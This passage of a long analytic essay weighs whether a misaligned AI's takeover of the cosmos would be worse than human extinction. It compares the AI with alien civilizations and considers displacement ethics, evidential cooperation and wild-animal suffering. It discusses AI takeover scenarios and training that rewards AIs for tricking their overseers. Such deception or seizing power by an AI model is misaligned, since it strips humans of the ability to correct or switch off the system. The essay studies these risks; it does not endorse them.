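Odd drives also don't have to produce bad behaviour. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make and are still reliable enough for many uses, and that a powerful AI with many odd drives might likewise behave safely. This makes a takeover seem less likely, but it is less relevant to the value of the AI's galaxies, because an AI that behaved safely would not have taken over.

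The same difficulty affects the evidence from current models. One forum commenter would rather have a being with the morality of Anthropic's Claude Opus rule the world than a person chosen at random. The commenter noted that today's morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, so nobody knows how well human values hold up in unfamiliar conditions either. But the commenter's preference for Claude comes from watching a model that people can still correct or switch off. People can no longer do either to an AI that has seized power, and the seizure is itself evidence about the AI's values.

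Greenblatt made this point to Barnett, who didn't think the evidence was strong. Its strength depends on how often each kind of AI would take over. Suppose 90% of advanced AIs have roughly human values and 10% have strange ones. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second would take over given the chance, only 23% of takeovers are by AIs with roughly human values. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the figure is 82%. Humans have staged many coups, so the rate in the first group may not be very low. Barnett added that people also mislead others about what they would do as dictators, and that evolution and culture reward deception in aliens as much as training does in AIs.

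Greenblatt was more worried about AIs that learn to pursue reward ruthlessly. In one scenario, an AI spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting text, much of it poor, and is then trained in a way that selects for getting results, including by tricking its overseers. (At one second per word or word fragment, the largest training sets of 2023 came to about 3 million years.) The scenario is somewhat worse than Greenblatt expects, but it shows how an AI could read a vast amount of human writing without living in anything like a human society.

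A takeover AI might also inherit only a little kindness. A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares argued that they seem about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its concern to humans. The critic objected that humans, our only example of a smart species, devote more than a millionth of theirs to weaker creatures. A millionth of the reachable region is about 20,000 galaxies. That would be wonderful for anyone who lived in them, but *m* would still be practically zero if the AI did nothing worthwhile with the rest.

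### What competition selects for

The typical alien species may not be typical of those that hold most of the space, because species that take more galaxies count for more. Suppose 80 gentle species settle 10 galaxies each and 20 ruthless ones take 100 each. The ruthless species are a fifth of the total but hold 71% of the galaxies, so an AI from Earth would mostly displace them.

This effect is weaker if kindness doesn't slow expansion much. The launches in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan need few resources, and a civilization that wants to fill galaxies with happy lives can send the same probes as one that wants paperclips. It would also lose little territory by thinking first. Suppose two civilizations expand towards each other at 80% of the speed of light, and one waits a million years before starting. The border between them moves by about 400,000 light-years, much less than the distance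 from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Kindness is a bigger disadvantage if it means leaving large regions alone, for instance because they contain life that might one day develop.

Competition inside a civilization may be more important. Maxime Riché, who wrote the essay series that proposed the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, describes the path to space as a series of winner-takes-almost-all races. Forms of life compete first, then planets, species, regions, countries, companies and individuals. The last winners are the people with the most influence over the first superintelligent AIs. On Earth there might be 10 to 10,000 of them, and Riché expects many to be seeking power or status. A few unkind members of an alien species might therefore decide what happens in the galaxies it settles, even if most of the species were kind.

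Riché also lists pressures in the other direction. Building spacecraft takes large projects, which reward trust, good reputations and the punishment of free riders. Civilizations with frequent conflicts and little empathy for the victims of war are more likely to destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons before they leave home, although Riché thinks such filters are much weaker than the races. Soares argues that if humans never build superintelligence, the more terrible their civilization is, the less interested it will probably be in spreading, because suppressing debate and new ideas also cripples science. That would be less reassuring about a tyranny with AI, because the AI could do the science while the tyranny continued to suppress debate.

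The pressure to cooperate may extend only to useful partners. Reciprocity and reputation give nobody a reason to care about a creature that can't return a favour or damage a reputation, such as a simulated worker or an animal on a newly settled planet. Competition could therefore produce aliens who deal honestly with each other but treat everyone else as a resource.

For the displaced aliens to do no better than the AI, though, competition would have to remove their concern for one another as well. A ruthless species may still want its own members to live well. Competition also shapes the AI, between companies in a hurry and perhaps between AIs that differ in their willingness to seize power, but there is no similar reason to expect it to want to look after anyone. Selection for ruthlessness lowers *c*, possibly by a lot, but not necessarily to *m*.

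### When aliens share some of our concerns

An AI that wants only molecular squiggles has no interest in hurting anyone, but aliens who care about other minds might, because cruelty and revenge are ways of caring what happens to someone. This is why Soares expects overlap with human values to make both the best and the worst galaxies more likely.

In a simple model, an alien galaxy is worth *k* with probability *p* and −*k* otherwise, where *k* is larger the closer the aliens' concerns are to ours. The average value is *k*(2*p* − 1). If *p* is 0.6, raising *k* from 0.1 to 1 raises the average from 0.02 to 0.2. If *p* is 0.4, the same change lowers it from −0.02 to −0.2. So learning that aliens resemble us should make us more hopeful about them only if we also think their galaxy is more likely to be good than bad.

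By Soares's odds, the displaced aliens would do better, with a 39% chance of a good future and a 6% chance of one worse than empty space. The average is therefore positive unless the bad galaxies are more than 6.5 times as bad as the good ones are good. People who simply add up value need only consider that average. For those who give extra weight to suffering, or who dislike risking whole galaxies, the break-even ratio is lower.

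If aliens do tend to use space badly, their success at alignment makes the outcome worse. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, since some people are sadists. Aliens could have worse preferences than ours and an AI that carries them out perfectly. If control by the aliens were worth −0.5 and control by a misaligned AI were worth 0, raising *q* from one third to two thirds would lower *a* from −0.17 to −0.33.

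An AI trained on human writing could have the same problem, because resembling us would make it less like the harmless maker of squiggles. In a discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter bet that an AI devoted to preserving the human species, and to nothing else people value, would be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. Another replied that such an AI would probably keep people unconscious in containers spread across the universe, because people who suffered might try to kill themselves. Nobody can settle this, but the AI in the example has learned to care about humans and still got something important wrong. Someone who defends takeover by saying that AIs are our heirs can't also assume that their galaxies will be neutral. Even a completely indifferent AI might cause suffering if pain were the simplest way to guide the worker machines it built.

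### Whether civilizations are worth about the same

Riché draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same facts. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out the *Civ-Similarity Hypothesis*, which is that a spacefaring civilization from Earth would produce about as much expected value with its resources as others would with theirs. The races narrow the possibilities, because most winners will probably be carbon-based, social and good at science, and will have evolved something like pleasure and pain to guide them towards food and away from injury. Riché doesn't claim that they will have our values, and the essay on the races leaves out the arguments against similarity.

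Much of the case rests on ignorance. Riché starts from the *mediocrity principle*, that we should assume we are typical until we have evidence otherwise, and argues that the available evidence is too weak to move us far from that assumption. Suppose, for example, that the true values of civilizations vary with a standard deviation of 1, and that our estimate of any one civilization has an error with a standard deviation of 10. If humanity looks better than average by some amount, a standard formula implies that we should expect it to actually be better by only 1/(1 + 10²) of that amount, or about 1%. *Alien counterfactuals* also starts by assuming that our values are average among expanding civilizations, but allows that evidence could change this.

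Treating the difference as noise is reasonable for a trait such as being a land animal, because nobody knows how that trait affects the far future. It is less reasonable for values themselves if people will judge the results by human values.

The hypothesis compares aliens with whatever humanity is likely to produce, including a misaligned AI, rather than with an aligned human future. Suppose humanity and the aliens each have a 50% chance of keeping control of AI, a successful civilization is worth 1, and a misaligned AI is worth 0. Then *a* is 0.5. With *s* at 0.64, extinction is worth 0.32 and takeover is worth 0, so the hypothesis supports the displacement argument even though it allows for alien failures. When a critic suggested that releasing a misaligned AI seemed fairly similar to letting other civilizations take over, Riché replied that the AI isn't a random draw from civilizations.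 Aliens may still align their AI with something good, but if a misaligned AI takes over, humanity has already failed to do so.

The same critic found Civ-Similarity implausible because people have some control over what humanity does and none over what aliens do. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns the expected value of each civilization, not how much people can change it at the margin. That is a fair reading, and the aliens presumably have reformers of their own, whose efforts already count towards the average. People's control over humanity makes it better than average only if they use that control better than aliens use theirs.

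The critic's other objection is harder to answer. If the best futures are enormously better than decent ones, nearly all expected value comes from the chance of reaching them. Suppose a decent future is worth 1 and an excellent one 10,000. If humanity has a 10% chance of an excellent future, aliens 0.1% and a misaligned AI 0.01%, and each otherwise achieves a decent one, their expected values are about 1,001, 11 and 2. The aliens are much better than the AI, and takeover is still worse than extinction. But with *s* at 0.64, the difference between takeover and extinction is about 5, only half a percent of the value lost when either one destroys the human future.

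Those probabilities are based on the assumption that people have a special advantage in finding what people would most value. If the best futures depend on something that any careful civilization would discover, such as which experiences are most worth having, the aliens' chance might also be 10%. Takeover would then be about 640 worse than extinction on the same scale. An AI could find the same answer, but it would need some reason to act on it.

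## Whether taking the space wrongs the aliens

The comparison so far covers only the value of what aliens would do with the space. Someone who seizes a neighbour's field wrongs the neighbour even if the neighbour farms it badly. Similarly, an AI from Earth might wrong aliens by taking the space, even if they would have done nothing valuable with it. Whether the AI wrongs them depends partly on what they lose, which could be their lives, space they would have reached later, or any chance of existing.

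### Who is left worse off

Suppose the AI's probes find a planet with 10 billion inhabitants and take it apart for material. This is *destruction*, the killing of a living civilization. On the *comparative account of harm*, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Each inhabitant loses the rest of their life, so the AI has harmed all 10 billion of them.

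If the AI takes an uninhabited galaxy that a living civilization would have settled 100 million years later, it displaces that civilization without killing anyone. The aliens who would have been born in that galaxy never exist, so they can't be worse off. It is harder to say whether the aliens back home are worse off, because taking the galaxy may change which of them are born. An act that affects who comes to exist can have bad results without leaving anyone worse off, which is known as the *non-identity problem*.

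The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. Conserving them would have changed when people had children, and a child conceived even a moment later would probably have come from a different sperm cell and so been a different person. The people who live with the shortage would therefore almost certainly never have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, the community has left none of them worse off, yet most people think it acted wrongly.

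The displaced aliens are in a similar position, but only after they find out about the AI. The AI's effects can't travel faster than light, so until then the same individuals are born at home whether or not it took the galaxy. Anyone alive when the news arrives can be worse off for losing the galaxy, especially settlers who have already left. But the news then changes what people do and, before long, who is born. Later generations may be poorer without the galaxy, but if the aliens had kept it, other individuals would have been born instead.

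The number of victims depends on what the aliens are like. Aliens who live for a billion years would themselves lose the galaxy. The non-identity problem also relies on the biology of eggs and sperm. Aliens who start new minds from stored files could create the same individuals whether or not the AI took the space, but those individuals would have less to live on if it did. In civilizations like these, displacement could harm nearly everyone.

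Preemption, as when the AI takes apart a planet of microbes that would have evolved into a civilization, is harder to condemn. In Parfit's example there are at least people with hard lives, and some philosophers use this to explain what went wrong. Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm people without leaving them worse off overall, as when a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift hits someone on the head. Others argue that people have a right not to be born into bad enough circumstances. Neither explanation helps here, because the preempted civilization has no members to suffer or to have rights. (Preemption could also prevent animals from evolving, which raises separate questions about their suffering.)

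Many people hold a *person-affecting view*, on which an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone who does or will exist. They should condemn destruction, and displacement if it has victims, but they will struggle to explain what is wrong with preemption. Total utilitarians judge all three by their effect on total well-being, so they can consider preemption worse than destruction. If one civilization would have contained another 10 billion lives and a second would have contained a trillion equally good ones, then on their view preempting the second is 100 times worse than destroying the first.

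Total utilitarianism can even favour killing. If 10 billion aliens have lives worth 100 points each, and the AI could use their planet to run a trillion minds with lives worth 2 points each, killing the aliens doubles the total. The choice would rarely be that stark, since a galaxy has billions of other planets and sparing one would barely lower the total. Some philosophers combine the two approaches, so they can call preemption a loss without saying it wrongs anyone. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they haven't explained in enough detail how to balance the two, so it is hard to tell how bad the loss would be.

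An AI can't always know which of these acts it will commit. When it aims a probe at a galaxy 300 million light-years away, it sees the galaxy as it was 300 million years ago, and at 80% of the speed of light the probe takes another 375 million years to arrive. In the last 675 million years, Earth went from a world of mostly microbes to one with cities. A probe sent to a galaxy that looked lifeless could therefore find inhabitants when it arrived, and whether it killed them would depend on the AI's instructions for that case.

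### Fair shares and prior claims

Soares suggests that people may value fairness for its own sake, and that much of the value of alien civilizations could come from their getting a just fraction of the universe. Taking that fraction would then be bad even if the aliens would have done little with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a wrong that doesn't depend on results. An airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race has wronged Smith, even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard.

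Soares thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. If humans held three times as much space as their alien neighbours, he wouldn't want them to give up a third of their stars to make the shares equal, because he expects humans to do far more good with those stars in most cases. That reason doesn't apply to a paperclip-making AI, which would do nothing good with the stars it kept.

An aligned human civilization might take the same galaxies as a misaligned AI, and the aliens who lost them would have the same grievance. So if any expansion from Earth is unfair to aliens, that counts against a good human future too. More plausibly, humanity has a fair share of its own. In that case, the AI steals humanity's share from humans, and it wrongs the aliens only if it takes more than that.

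Nobody knows how large the shares should be. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) lists several ways to weigh the interests of civilizations, such as one vote per civilization, one vote per person, or extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. Suppose Earth has 10 billion people, an alien civilization has 80 billion, and 90 galaxies lie between them. Earth gets 45 galaxies if each civilization counts equally, but only 10 if each person does. Bostrom warns against picking whichever scheme seems fairest to us and insisting on it.

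People could instead argue that a galaxy belongs to whoever reaches it first or whoever lives nearest. Say a galaxy is 300 million light-years from Earth and 200 million from some aliens, who start expanding 200 million years after the AI does. If both travel at 80% of the speed of light, the AI arrives after 375 million years and the aliens after 450 million, even though the aliens live closer. A rule of first arrival would excuse every displacement, because displacing someone from unsettled space means getting there before them. A rule of proximity would protect the space around a living civilization, but not the space around one that hasn't evolved yet.

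Space might also belong to everyone. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, lists a 1960 proposal that outer space is common to all nations, including rational creatures on other worlds. An AI that kept every galaxy it reached would violate such a rule, but so would most of the spacefaring aliens in the models above. E-International Relations' *What’s Wrong with Outer Space Colonialism?* argues that the problem with colonialism doesn't depend only on whether the space is empty. Someone could therefore object to taking a galaxy that nobody has reached, but would still have to explain why it is wrong.

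In the 1950s and 1960s, the lawyers Andrew Haley and Ernst Fasan tried to work out a law between intelligent species, which they called *metalaw*. Its basic rule was to treat others as they want to be treated, rather than as you would want to be. Bohlander, in *Metalaw*, objects that the two sides' demands can cancel out. If the AI and the aliens both want a galaxy, the rule requires each to leave it to the other, and no court exists to settle the matter. Bohlander thinks only a compromise could avoid conflict in such cases, and points out that humans proposed all these principles without knowing what any other species thinks of them.

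### Responsibility for what people build

People might be responsible for an AI they had released into the universe, much as a dog's owner is responsible if the dog kills a neighbour's sheep. The owner owes the neighbour something even if wolves would have killed the sheep the following week. Bostrom compares people in this position to parents, who have moral and prudential reasons to raise their children to be good citizens.

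People's responsibility for an AI they build gives them a reason to regard takeover as worse than extinction, even if the aliens would do nothing valuable. A pandemic that killed everyone on Earth would take nothing from the aliens, but an AI that people built could take space that aliens had a claim to. Responsibility also matters if the aliens would later have lost their galaxies to an AI of their own, because people on Earth would not be to blame for that AI. But responsibility doesn't by itself make an act wrong. If preempting a civilization doesn't wrong it, building an AI that preempts it doesn't wrong it either.

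### Sparing space as evidence about others

A commenter on the forum question raised evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that our choices are evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. This gives a reason to spare space even if the aliens have no claim to it.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) starts with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Whatever your copy does, you get more by defecting. But the copy reasons exactly as you do, so you will either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better for you. Causal decision theory, on its usual reading, still recommends defecting because your choice doesn't cause the copy's, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. The argument for cooperating also applies to a near-copy who differs only in shoe colour, and less strongly to agents who differ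 more.

Helping agents who reason somewhat as we do can benefit us, even though we will never meet most of them and the ones we help may be unable to help us in return. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three think alike, each does best by helping.

Nguyen and Aldred illustrate the possible gains with a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. Each agent can take $1 for their own values or have $3 split evenly among all the agents' values. Suppose that whatever you choose, each agent who shares your values becomes 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose it too, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. Taking the dollar then earns your values about $21 in total, while sharing earns about $30. Almost all of the $30 comes from sharing by agents whose values differ from yours. If your choice were only about a third as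 strong as evidence about them as it is about agents who share your values, instead of half as strong, the advantage of sharing would disappear. Nguyen and Aldred call this ratio highly contested.

Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* gives a more general model. In a simplified version, a fraction *f* of distant civilizations share our values and the rest share none of them. Our choice gives us *r* times as much evidence about what the rest will choose as about what the civilizations like ours will choose. We can benefit either our own values by *x* units or a random civilization's values by 1 unit.

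If we help ourselves, the civilizations like us tend to do the same, which is worth *f·x* to us. If we help a random civilization, both groups tend to do that, and a fraction *f* of their help goes to values like ours. That is worth *f* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)·*r*). Helping a random civilization is therefore better if

*x* < *f* + (1 − *f*)·*r*.

Without the evidential argument, it would be better only if *x* were below *f*. Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 0.18 and *r* about a third. With those values, the argument raises the threshold for *x* from 0.18 to 0.45, so benefits to a random civilization count about 2.5 times as much as they would without it. Finnveden calls these inputs terrible and expects that with more thought the multiplier would fall between 1.5 and 10.

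Even so, Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, expects the argument to have only a minor effect on the case for preventing human extinction from causes other than AI. People would probably still care less than half as much about a random alien civilization's values as about their own, and aliens wouldn't settle all the space that humanity left. Finnveden thinks the argument matters more for efforts to make a misaligned AI treat aliens better. It also requires caring about what happens in places that nothing from Earth can ever reach, because most of the benefits would go there.

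### The cosmic host

Bostrom argues that powerful civilizations, superintelligences or even gods probably exist somewhere, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be living in a simulation. He calls those whose preferences dominate at the largest scale the *cosmic host*. Its members might have developed norms, either by dealing with one another directly or by predicting how others would choose, as in evidential cooperation.

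If such norms exist, people might have reasons to follow them and to build AI that does. One reason is prudence, since the host might treat newcomers according to how they behave. Bostrom also compares humanity to a guest who ought to follow the rules of the house, and to a passenger in a sleeping compartment who ought to leave the window open because everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. The host presumably understands most things better than we do, and that may include morality.

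An AI that took all the space it could would be a bad guest. Bostrom suggests that the host might therefore want us to solve alignment, because human values are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. But if most of the host's members are misaligned AIs, and such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, they might prefer that we fail and produce another. Deferring to the host could then favour the AI over the aliens whose space it takes.

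The argument also depends on five conditions. Advanced civilizations must be similar enough to coordinate, care about regions they don't control, and agree on some norms. Those norms must give us a reason to obey them, and an AI must be able to work out what they are. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 17%. Coordination would be slow, since a question and its answer would take 600 million years to travel between galaxies 300 million light-years apart. Many civilizations might have no interest in distant strangers, or might obey only because a stronger neighbour forced them to, in which case the norms wouldn't be shared.

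Even if all five conditions hold, nobody knows what the norms about space are. They might protect a young civilization's surroundings or give every galaxy to whoever reaches it first. Bostrom says more about the humble, cooperative attitude newcomers should take than about the norms themselves. His argument supports building an AI that would look for such norms and respect them, but it doesn't show that displacement violates them.

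### Aliens who would not return the favour

Soares's ant-people, who trade with humans only because they can't kill humans, would take every galaxy within reach of Earth if they could. Destroying them would still harm them, because they would lose their lives. People may kill in self-defence, but the AI can't claim self-defence against aliens who pose no threat to it. Soares says his goodwill towards such creatures doesn't depend on their returning it. The AI's builders would also be responsible for what it does to aliens who bear them no goodwill, just as a dog's owner has to pay for the sheep it kills even if the sheep belong to a rude neighbour.

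Whether the ant-people keep their claim to a fair share depends on where the claim comes from. If it comes from an agreement that leaves everyone better off, aliens who would never honour the agreement can't appeal to it. If they have a right to some space simply because they need it to live, as Soares's remarks about a just fraction might suggest, they keep that right even if they would never honour an agreement. Rules that assign space to whoever arrives first or lives nearest are more like agreements. A civilization that respected the borders of neighbours who ignored its own could lose a lot of space, and few people would think it had to keep respecting them.

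Evidential cooperation can justify sparing aliens who don't reciprocate, but only if agents who share their values cooperate somewhere. Finnveden's model leaves out civilizations that never face a similar choice, because our choice isn't evidence about theirs. Nguyen and Aldred recommend promoting the values of agents who also cooperate in this way. Evidential cooperation would therefore give us a reason to spare the ant-people's galaxies only if some cooperative agents elsewhere wanted ant-people to have them. A civilization that hasn't evolved yet can't return a favour, but distant agents who share the values it would have had might want it to get the chance to develop.

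## Preempting alien biospheres and the suffering in them

Many planets with animals may never produce a spacefaring civilization. Earth had animals for more than half a billion years before one species began sending things into space. If an AI from Earth took apart a planet that would never produce such a civilization, it wouldn't displace one, but it would kill everything that lived there and prevent all the lives that would have followed, many of which might have been short and painful. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asks whether a paperclip-making AI might therefore reduce suffering, and answers "maybe".

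The argument that it would needs five premises:

1. In the space the AI would take, some planets have sentient animals or would have them later.
2. Those animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, or at least enough suffering to make the world worse.
3. If the AI didn't come, nobody else would end or relieve that suffering.
4. The AI would kill the animals or stop them from evolving.
5. The AI would create less suffering than it removed.

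Even if all five are true, they show only that the AI's expansion removes some suffering. Whether takeover is better than extinction also depends on what else would happen in the same space.

An AI that tried to collect as much energy as possible would probably kill the animals whether or not it needed their planet. If it surrounded their star with collectors, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the planet would lose its sunlight and freeze. An AI that expanded quietly, with a few dormant probes around each star, would leave the animals as they were. The other premises are harder to assess.

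### Adding biospheres to the comparison

The comparison so far has treated any space that aliens don't settle as worth zero, but animals may live there. Let *B* be the value of the wild biospheres that would persist if nothing from Earth expanded, but that the AI would end or prevent. *B* is on the same scale as before, where an aligned human future in the whole space is worth 1. Extinction is then worth *s·a* + *B*, and takeover is worse than extinction only if *m* is below that sum.

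Suppose aliens would settle 64% of the space, their use of it is worth 0.1 per unit, and the AI's use is worth nothing. Without biospheres, extinction is worth 0.064 and takeover is worse. If *B* is −0.1, extinction is worth −0.036 and takeover is less bad. This reversal depends on the low value of the aliens' use of space. If that were worth 0.5 per unit, extinction would be worth 0.22 even with the same *B*. And if wild animals' lives are good on balance, *B* is positive and takeover does more harm than the earlier calculations implied.

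*B* covers only the biospheres that everyone else would leave alone. Suppose the wild biospheres in the space are evenly spread and worth −0.1 in total, and the aliens would clear every one in the 64% they settled. Then only 36% of the biospheres would persist, so *B* is −0.036, extinction is worth 0.028, and takeover is again worse than extinction. With these numbers, the aliens would have to end the suffering in about 56% of the biospheres in their territory to make takeover the worse outcome. The calculation counts destroying a planet for its metal as removing the same amount of suffering as curing every animal on it.

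### Whether wild animals' lives are bad on balance

The usual argument starts with how animals reproduce. In a stable population, each parent leaves one surviving offspring on average, however many it produces. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, reports that a trout lays between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog between 6,000 and 20,000. Only a handful reach adulthood. Many die before they can feel anything, but most of those that become sentient starve or are eaten. A young fish or frog with a few days to live is a far more typical wild animal than the healthy adult deer people tend to picture.

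The answer depends on how bad each early death is, as well as how many there are. Suppose a pair of bullfrogs lays 10,000 eggs in its lifetime, 1,000 of the young live long enough to feel something, and two become adults. Each adult has a good life worth 100 points. If each of the 998 short lives is worth −1, the family's total is −798. If each is worth −0.1, because death comes quickly or a tadpole feels very little, the total is about +100. Nobody knows how to measure which value is closer to the truth.

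The weight given to small animals matters even more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, put the number of wild vertebrates at about 10,000 times the number of humans, and the number of insects and spiders at between 100 million and 10 billion times. In their rough model, a future in which people spread through space and take animals with them comes out positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Suppose a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect. Then 100 million insects count as much as 100 people by the first rule and 100,000 people by the second.

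*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* gives an evolutionary reason to expect suffering to be common. Pain steers animals away from injury, illness and predators, and there is some evidence that punishments guide behaviour more effectively than rewards. Missing a reward can also be frustrating, whereas avoiding a punishment usually isn't enjoyable. This makes it plausible that natural selection produces a lot of suffering, but it doesn't establish whether suffering outweighs happiness. An animal that is rarely in danger could spend most of its life mildly content, even if it learned to be careful through pain.

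Some researchers think the balance is positive. The same manuscript cites work by Gregory Mikkelson, and by Heather Browning and Walter Veit, that gives the idea some support, but argues that their arguments are weak and justify uncertainty at most. It also rejects the balance as a test. One person may think that a turtle's pleasure in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings, while another thinks that no amount of pleasure can make up for an animal burning alive in a wildfire. Someone with the second view, which is a strict suffering-focused one, can conclude from one such fire that *B* is negative, without adding up the lives in the biosphere. But on that view *a* will probably be negative too.

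Other people don't judge a biosphere by how its animals feel. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (Tomasik 2014) describes the ideas of Michael Mautner, who wants to maximize the total mass of living things added up over time, measured in kilogram-years. Sivula supports a milder view with a thought experiment about the last person on Earth, who knows that all other life will die painlessly after her and could save some of it with a fair amount of effort. If she doesn't, no human is worse off, yet most people feel she has done something wrong. On either view a living planet has value even if its animals suffer, so *B* could be positive no matter how many of them starve.

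### What would carry over to alien animals

Most of the relevant literature is about *directed panspermia*, which means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that they will survive and evolve there. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), the philosopher Gary David O'Brien argues that if sentient animals evolved on such a planet, the mission's value would probably be negative, because the features of natural selection that explain the prevalence of suffering on Earth would operate there too. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term results. They agree on this even though, according to Sandberg in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, one of them leans towards the view that life is valuable in itself and the other towards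 the view that only welfare matters.

Suffering is harder to predict in native alien life than in life seeded from Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* gives two reasons to expect seeded animals to suffer about as much as animals here: Earth's history is the only example we have, and the new animals would descend from Earth's organisms. Only the first reason applies to life that began independently, and it is weak because it rests on a single example.

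The argument from competition carries over best. Wherever organisms can multiply faster than their supply of food or light, some must die without reproducing. But they don't have to die in huge numbers, since a species can have few offspring and look after them, and they don't have to feel anything. On a planet of plants and microbes, trillions of organisms could die this way without any suffering. For suffering to be widespread, natural selection must also have produced minds guided by something like pain, and the young that die in large numbers must have such minds.

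Tomasik expects most extraterrestrials to be more like bacteria or plants, though he thinks it moderately likely that intelligent species tend to be conscious, since consciousness seems useful for planning and for modelling oneself. Sivula allows that consciousness, or the way suffering works on Earth, could be an unfortunate anomaly. Suppose that half of all living planets develop animals, half of those animals are sentient, and their lives are bad on balance in 60% of cases and just as good in the other 40%. A living planet is then, on average, only 5% as bad as one that certainly has suffering animals, partly because the good cases offset most of the bad ones.

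The number of such planets depends on which evolutionary steps are hard. If life itself almost never starts, nearly every planet the AI reaches will be lifeless, and both *s* and *B* will be close to zero. If animals evolve easily but almost never develop technology, the region could have an enormous number of planets with animals and hardly any aliens to settle it. The argument is strongest in this scenario, because *s·a* is close to zero and nobody else would come to end or relieve the suffering.

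### How large *B* could be

Even in that case, *B* would probably be tiny. Tomasik points out that life confined to planets captures very little of the energy stars emit. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, while a civilization that surrounded the sun with collectors could use nearly all of it.

This makes the value of −0.1 in the example very hard to reach. Suppose every star in the region had a planet as full of animals as Earth. For *B* to be −0.1, each unit of sunlight reaching those planets would have to result in more than 200 million times as much harm as the good an aligned human civilization would do with the same amount. If the harm and the good were equal, *B* would be about −0.0000000005. The aliens' use of space contributed 0.064 in the example, which is more than 100 million times the size of that value.

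These figures assume that a civilization would use most of the starlight, and for something that matters morally. A civilization of a few contented people and a lot of idle machinery might not outweigh the animals so decisively. But a civilization could waste 99.9% of its energy and still have about two million times as much as the animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* makes a similar judgement about Earth, that the suffering in nature today is massive but far smaller than the good or harm that people's technologically advanced descendants could do.

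A very small *B* can still decide the comparison if everything else is exactly zero. If no aliens would ever reach the space, and the AI would build nothing but mindless paperclips, then takeover and extinction would differ away from Earth only in what happened to wild animals on other planets. But *m* would have to be extraordinarily close to zero. Tomasik expects a generally intelligent paperclip maker to experiment on sentient creatures and to need large numbers of possibly sentient robots for its mines and factories. If one part in two billion of the AI's energy went to minds that suffered as much per unit of energy as wild animals do, their suffering would equal all the animal suffering the AI had removed.

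The energy gap also affects the preemption of civilizations. Suppose the animals on a planet will go on suffering for as long as their sun shines, but have a small chance of evolving into a civilization that uses all the sun's light. If that civilization would do as much good with each unit of energy as the animals' lives do harm, a chance of more than one in two billion would make the planet worth leaving alone. The chance of a bad civilization counts just as heavily in favor of preemption. In both cases, the present animals have little effect on the result.

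### Aliens who might help, and aliens who might spread the problem

The argument assumes that nobody else would deal with the suffering. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish all suffering, coined the phrase *cosmic rescue missions* for expeditions to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Aliens who cared about these animals might send such missions. They could do better than the AI, which would leave the planet lifeless, because an animal that no longer starves or gets parasites might have a life worth living. An AI that displaced these aliens would take away the animals' best chance of such a life.

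Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to estimate, for humanity's descendants, whether rescue could make expansion worthwhile even to someone who cares only about reducing harm. They call their inputs wild guesses. They assume a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that people would care about on reflection, and that the descendants would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving whatever is going badly. They also assume that the descendants would spend 40 times as much on things people would approve of as on things people would abhor. On these guesses, about 5% of the relevant resources reduce existing harm, on average, and 2.5% create new harm, so expansion reduces harm on balance.

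Wild animal suffering alone isn't enough to support that conclusion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that a given amount of resources can relieve as much harm as it can create, and they acknowledge that the universe may not contain enough existing harm to use up the resources meant for relieving it. A civilization that controlled whole stars would run out of suffering animals to help almost immediately, while the 2.5% that creates new harm would have no such limit. Their estimate therefore holds only if the universe contains much more existing harm than animals could account for. They mention that people might come to care about something as widespread as fundamental physics.

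Tomasik also doubts rescue because environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people wouldn't want to spend the energy unless they also planned to mine the planet. He was thinking of humans, but aliens could have the same disagreements. They might also spread wild animals instead of helping them. Scattering small capsules of microbes is much easier than sending probes that can look after an ecosystem, and more planets can support life than already have it. Sivula mentions a proposal by Claudius Gros to target certain planets of small red stars, where oxygen may have prevented life from starting even though life could thrive there now. These stars last so long that aliens who carried out such a plan could give otherwise lifeless planets biospheres that far outlast Earth's.

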